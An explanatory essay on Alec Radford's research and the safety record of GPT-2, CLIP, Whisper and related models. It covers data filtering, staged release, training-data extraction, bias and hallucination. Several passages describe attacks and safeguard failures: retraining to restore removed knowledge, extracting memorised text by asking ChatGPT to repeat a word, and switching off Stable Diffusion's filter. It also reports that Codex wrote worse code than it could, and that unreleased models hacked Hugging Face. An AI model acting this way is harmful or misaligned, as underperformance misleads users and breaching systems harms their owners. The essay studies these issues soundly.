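When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of. Adding an instruction to write correct code didn't fix this, and the gap was wider for larger models. This happened because Codex had been trained to produce whatever is likely to come next, and buggy code tends to follow buggy code. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment rather than incompetence, because the model could do the task but didn't. They expected the problem to get worse as models grew.

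### Filtering single tokens

Human feedback and similar methods remove little of what a model learned in pretraining. A clever prompt or a little retraining can restore suppressed abilities, and if a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop a model from learning the unwanted material in the first place. Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, is the first author.

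Rathi and Radford started from an oddity in GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from scraps such as "like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile", even though its training pages were in English. If a model can learn from a few words inside an unrelated page, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the page and let the scrap through, or throw out a page of useful text to remove one line. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens.

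Dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, barely show up in models small enough for two researchers to train, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology. For example, in the invented sentence "The bridge closed after a driver suffered a myocardial infarction near the toll booth", a classifier might mark "myocardial infarction" as medical.

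| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, if the page counts as medical | nothing | nothing |
| Loss masking | the whole sentence | every word except "myocardial infarction" |
| Token removal | "The bridge closed after a driver suffered a ■ ■ near the toll booth" | every word except the two blanks |

In the notation of the GPT paper, both token methods minimize

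L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where mᵢ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. Loss masking keeps the sentence readable, but the model still sees the medical words as context and may learn something about them. Token removal prevents that, at the price of leaving holes in the text.

To mark the medical tokens, Rathi and Radford began with an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's language models. Anthropic's Claude models described each latent and picked out the medical ones, and about 600 remained after a check on the quality of the descriptions. A token counted as medical if at least two of these latents were unusually active on it. Its neighbors also counted if at least one medical latent was active on them, and the program repeated this step until nothing changed. This allowed it to mark all of "insert the catheter" rather than just the last word.

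Running a nine-billion-parameter model over all the training text would have taken too much compute. The researchers instead used these labels, which covered 8.2 million tokens, to train a much smaller classifier. It reads text in both directions because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89, which here means that it rarely missed medical tokens or marked harmless ones. A larger, general-purpose model scored 0.81.

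They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they measured the loss on medical text and calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. By the scaling laws, loss changes slowly with compute, so the difference in loss is smaller than the 7,000-fold figure suggests.

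In a more direct test, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities held up, though token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly. Claude also graded their written answers to common health questions. Token filtering made these answers 10 times less correct according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times according to a figure caption. The answers were poor, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

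To test how hard it would be for an attacker with the weights to restore the medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford retrained each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. They compared the filtering methods with RMU, a leading "unlearning" method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU. Loss masking took 3 times as many and document filtering 1.5 times. As models grew, attacks on all the methods needed less training relative to pretraining, but RMU weakened fastest.

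O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Deep Ignorance* that document filtering works in larger models and on a subject closer to the real danger. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering caused no measurable loss of other abilities.

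One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a danger to refuse to help with it. Earlier studies had found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach to handle toxic requests. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

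Rathi and Radford think that refusal is easy to learn here because the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Toxicity is harder, since toxic text often uses ordinary words. Consistent with this, the filtered models were nearly as good as the unfiltered one at telling medical text from other text, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole removed subject, but would have trouble getting it to treat parts of that subject differently.

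### What filtering leaves open

Medicine is a convenient test subject because it is a large field with its own vocabulary. Knowledge useful for building a weapon overlaps with ordinary biology and chemistry, so a classifier would probably make more mistakes there. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Stricter filtering can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text. The classifier also selects text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine.

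It is also uncertain whether the trend will continue in larger models. The results up to 1.8 billion parameters are encouraging, but GPT-3 was already about a hundred times larger in 2020. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

A filtered model might also pick up the knowledge from its prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 biology questions and preceded each with a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, stopped them from using the summaries. But no defense withstood an attack that combined retraining with the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right document can read it themselves, so the model adds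 little. That is less reassuring if the model can explain a document they wouldn't understand. Both teams recommend filtering as one layer of protection among several.

### talkie

Radford's other project since leaving OpenAI filters training data by date. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a language model with 13 billion parameters (*Introducing talkie*). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. The cutoff follows copyright law, because works from 1930 had just entered the public domain in the United States. Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported the project with money and computing power.

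The main scientific use of such a model is to separate reasoning from memory. A modern model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data, but a test written in 2021 can't be in the training data of a model whose text ends in 1930. For comparison, the team built a modern twin with the same design and training compute, but trained it on web pages. The twin did better on average, though about half of the gap disappeared when the team left out questions that made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. Some of the remaining gap may come from poor transcription of scanned books. In a controlled test, models trained on standard machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

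Levine's team also gave HumanEval, the Codex test, to models trained on the old text, with a few Python functions in the prompt as examples. With 100 attempts per problem, these models solved a few problems, far fewer than models trained on the web, and the number rose slowly with model size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is modest evidence that a model can apply an idea (here, reversing an operation) in a setting absent from its training data.

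The filter let some later history through. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the released model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such material can get through when old documents have wrong dates or contain modern introductions and footnotes. Safety filters could have similar problems, because danger is a much less clear criterion than a date. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge talkie's answers during chat training, which introduced modern habits, and one version began answering in listicles.

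In *A Language Model from 1913*, outside researchers Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that talkie scored about the same on a test of everyday common sense as the largest GPT-2 from 2019, which has about an eighth as many parameters. They also asked the chat version about 1,744 historical events. It gave the right year and accurate details for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none after it. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, it showed knowledge of 0.9% of the later events. Leaks of later information into the training data therefore seem rare, but the test may have missed some, since the model couldn't recall most of the earlier events either.

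*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Of seven open models, talkie was the best at giving genuine period answers a higher probability than false or anachronistic ones. It was much worse at writing its own answers, on tasks such as composing a passage that a given magazine might have printed. Its chat version scored 32.9 on these, against 71.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose training data includes a century of later writing about the period. For now, a model trained only on old text is a better record of how people wrote than a large modern model, but is worse at imitating them.

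In April the team said it was training a GPT-3-level model and hoped to release it over the summer. At the end of May, talkie's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed only the original model, its chat version and the modern twin. In September, Underwood and colleagues reported tests of only these three, and no release of the larger model has been found.

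## What happened when the models were released and used

A developer who filters dangerous text out of the training data can publish a model's weights with less fear of misuse. OpenAI had no such safeguard for GPT-2 in 2019, so it limited who could get the model.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, a post that lists Radford first among seven authors. OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and the smallest of four versions of the model. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the training data because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam, abuse and impersonations.

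When OpenAI announced that it would not release the full GPT-2 model, it called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. The announcement doesn't contain the words "too dangerous to release", although The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* repeats the popular story that OpenAI described the model that way. OpenAI expected others to copy GPT-2, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences. In May, it adopted a plan to release larger versions step by step while watching for misuse.

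| Date (2019) | Version released | Also released |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | sample texts from all four versions, and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | a detector for GPT-2's text |

Critics first complained that GPT-2 was overhyped. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) quotes the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who called the results "interesting but not surprising" and thought dozens of labs could have produced them within a month or two. The Next Web blamed the alarming headlines partly on OpenAI briefing selected journalists before the announcement, though it called this normal practice. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI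 and cited GPT-2's results on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word. GPT-2's perplexity was 8.6, against 99 for the previous best system. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and a score of 8.6 means GPT-2 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among nine equally likely words.

Other critics thought secrecy would do more harm than good. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that a bomb kills people whether or not they know about it, but a faked photograph loses much of its power once the public knows that such fakes exist. On this view, Photoshop did little damage because everyone had heard of it, and the best protection against GPT-2 was to let people try it. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. Knowing that fake text exists doesn't help a reader pick it out, however, which weakens the comparison with Photoshop.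 Zhang also criticized the quality of GPT-2's unselected samples, until Radford pointed out that the article linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang then conceded that the unselected samples were much closer to the showcased ones.

The best-supported objection was that others could build their own GPT-2. Within a day of the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that this would cost about $100,000. That would stop small research groups but not a government running a disinformation campaign, which Howard considered the most likely threat. But he valued the few months of warning and could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

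Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that spring with computing power donated by Google. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he then changed his mind. In an *Addendum*, he reported that tests made with OpenAI's help showed the copy was far weaker than the original, with a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA.

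By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size version. Later that month, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, released one with colleagues. *OpenGPT-2* valued the computing at about $50,000 and reported results similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. The team had tried several times to reach Radford and his co-authors for missing details, without success.

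Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output, so withholding them slowed people trying to detect fake text more than people trying to copy the models. OpenAI had partly met this objection in May by publishing sample texts from the versions it was still withholding, which anyone could use to train a detector. But outsiders couldn't retrain the full model and test whether detectors still worked on it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the release as practice, saying the field would one day need examples of how to handle dangerous research and had to create them.

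### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI gave four universities and research centers early access to the larger versions. Radford co-wrote the report on their findings and the release, with OpenAI's Irene Solaiman as lead author.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's articles. In an early test, 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, the average credibility score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model, but most of the gain in credibility was already public in August with the 774-million version.

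The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and the model produced propaganda for each ideology. This shows that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group had tried it or would gain much from it.

OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's texts. The company thought a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for practical use. Suppose that 1,000 of a million articles are machine-written, and that a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 950 machine-written articles but also 49,950 human-written ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged articles are machine-written. That share rises to half at 99.9% accuracy and to about 91% at 99.99%.

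OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. The quiet period is weak evidence about whether the caution was necessary, because the public didn't have the model OpenAI was worried about for most of that time, and well-made fake text is hard to notice. For example, someone might start out thinking that the full model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If a dangerous but mostly withheld model had a 10% chance of being seriously misused in a way OpenAI learned of, the probability of nine quiet months would be 90% if the model was dangerous and 100% if it was harmless. That person's estimate that the model is dangerous would drop only from 50% to 47%.

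Anyone could download the full GPT-2 model from November 2019, so the years after that are a better test of how dangerous it was. But even years without serious misuse wouldn't settle whether OpenAI was right to delay the release, since nobody knew in February 2019 how people would use the model.

### From open weights to internal models

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and its successors but kept their weights private. In October 2022, Sam Altman emailed the board to propose that OpenAI publish a model about as capable as GPT-3. In the email, which Willison (2026) reproduces from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, he said the aim was to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new rivals to raise money. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a strong model, Altman said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about openness (quoted in uzyn,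 *OpenAI on Open AI Strategy*).

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b that August, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Radford had left eight months earlier. This time OpenAI tested for deliberate misuse before release. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. They had also filtered some material on weapons out of the pretraining data.

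When Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had far stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. The Decoder reported that the model produced 181 working attacks on one test using flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor had produced two. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies so that they could fix their software first. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described another model that its staff used heavily but that it had no plans to release.

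By November some employees wanted to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described debates at both companies about keeping future frontier models internal or not training them at all. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and recent incidents support this. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people might misuse GPT-2, and withholding the weights kept the model from them. Withholding weights gives much less protection against a model that can attack other computers while its developers are testing it.

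### Training text extracted from GPT-2

GPT-2's release plan covered what people might make the model write, but not what the model might reveal about its training data. Radford and colleagues had noted in the GPT-2 paper that it could reproduce texts that appeared many times in the data, such as the Gettysburg Address. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that it had also memorized obscure passages, some found in only one document. Two of the authors worked at OpenAI, but Radford was not among them.

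Carlini's group generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2 and looked for ones to which the model gave a suspiciously high probability. One of their tests compared GPT-2's loss on a passage with the passage's size after ordinary compression. A line that repeats one word has a low loss and also compresses well. A phone number is hard to compress, so if GPT-2 gives it a high probability, it was probably in the training data. The researchers used several such tests to select 1,800 candidates, searched for them online, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They confirmed that 604 were memorized. Of these, 78 contained personal names or contact details, including one person's email address, phone number and street address.

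The extracted text came from public web pages, which limits the harm in this case, but the same attack could work on a model trained on private messages or medical records. Larger versions of GPT-2 had memorized more than smaller ones. Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent the attack, because it needs only the model's outputs and their probabilities. Many of the same researchers, but not Radford, wrote a follow-up, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which extracted memorized text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

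### CLIP's labels and surveillance uses

OpenAI published CLIP's weights, starting with the smaller versions in January 2021, but never released its 400 million training pairs. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the pairs were unfiltered and that CLIP had learned many social biases from them. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), which Radford co-authored, examined these biases more closely.

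OpenAI researchers had CLIP classify 10,000 photos of faces from FairFace, a collection balanced by race. Besides labels for race and gender, they included insulting ones such as "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal". CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the people overall. The rate was about 14% for Black people and under 8% for every other racial group. CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

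CLIP mislabeled children especially often, so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again. The table shows the share of people whom CLIP labeled as criminals or animals.

| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |

Both tests used the same photos and the same model. CLIP has to choose the closest label from the list it is given, and the first list had no good label for a small child. CLIP's error rate changes with the labels each user chooses, so a developer can't measure it once and publish it as a property of the model.

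Agarwal and colleagues also tested CLIP on surveillance. It picked the right description of the scene for 91.8% of 515 security camera images, but accuracy dropped to 51.1% when they added a wrong description that was close to the right one. CLIP correctly named the celebrity in 59.2% of photos when choosing among 100 names, and in 43.3% when choosing among 1,000. Specialized systems did better, but unlike CLIP they need training data for each task. OpenAI's documentation ruled out surveillance and face recognition and advised against using CLIP in any finished product, but OpenAI had no way to enforce this because the weights were public.

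### Datasets and image generators

The German nonprofit LAION used CLIP to build the kind of dataset that OpenAI had kept private. Its volunteers collected images and their captions from a public archive of the web, used CLIP to score the similarity between each image and its caption, and discarded the pairs that scored low. In LAION-5B, released in 2022, the cutoff for English captions was 0.28. Roughly 5.85 billion pairs remained, about a tenth of the original number. Radford was not an author of LAION's papers.

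The filter passed on CLIP's faults. Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe tested CLIP in 2021 on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.308, and one calling her an astronaut scored 0.276. LAION's cutoff at the time was 0.3, so the filter would have kept the first caption and rejected the second. Yiqi Lin and colleagues found in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) that about half the images in LAION's English collection contained text, which the captions often repeated. Training on such data rewards a model for reading the text and ignoring the rest of the picture. The same weakness made CLIP mistake an apple for an iPod.

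Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from August 2022, depended on CLIP in several ways. Its developers trained it on part of LAION-5B and used CLIP's text network to turn a user's request into numbers that guide the image. Its safety filter also used CLIP, blocking any image whose embedding was too close to one of 17 forbidden concepts. Users could switch the filter off by changing the code.

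In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of being child sexual abuse material. Outside organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them. There was no reason to expect LAION's CLIP filter to stop them, because it checks only whether a caption matches its image, and an accurate caption of a criminal image scores well. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, but it could not recall models that others had already trained on the original. Thiel could find the material because LAION had published its links, but outsiders can't search CLIP's own training data this way.

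### Whisper's invented sentences

Radford was first author of the 2022 paper on Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings from the internet and released with open weights. One part of the network turns the sound into lists of numbers. The other part is a language model much like GPT, which predicts each token of the transcript from those numbers and the tokens before it. Using the earlier tokens helps Whisper guess unclear words, but it can also lead it to write a plausible sentence that nobody spoke. The Whisper paper already mentions transcripts with no relation to the audio.

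In *Careless Whisper* (2024), a paper Radford did not co-write, Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up facts about someone. In one recording, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a knife and the killing of several people to the transcript.

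Whisper's rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Whisper was more likely to invent text when recordings had longer silences, which may explain the difference, since people with aphasia pause more. An error rate of 1% is low for subtitles but not for medical notes. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, which deleted the original recordings, so nobody could check a doubtful sentence against them. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper for high-risk decisions.

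Later work has tested what Whisper does when nobody is speaking. In 2025, Mateusz Barański and colleagues played it many kinds of noise and found that it repeatedly invented the same few phrases. They listed these phrases and deleted them from later transcripts, which reduced the error rate. The same year, Yingzhi Wang and colleagues switched off the attention heads in the part of Whisper that writes the text, one at a time. Three of the 20 heads accounted for over 75% of the inventions on recordings of city noise. Retraining only those three on sounds without speech cut the inventions by more than 80% and barely affected accuracy on ordinary speech. Wang's group measured this reduction on noise, so it may not carry over to the halting speech in Koenecke's recordings.
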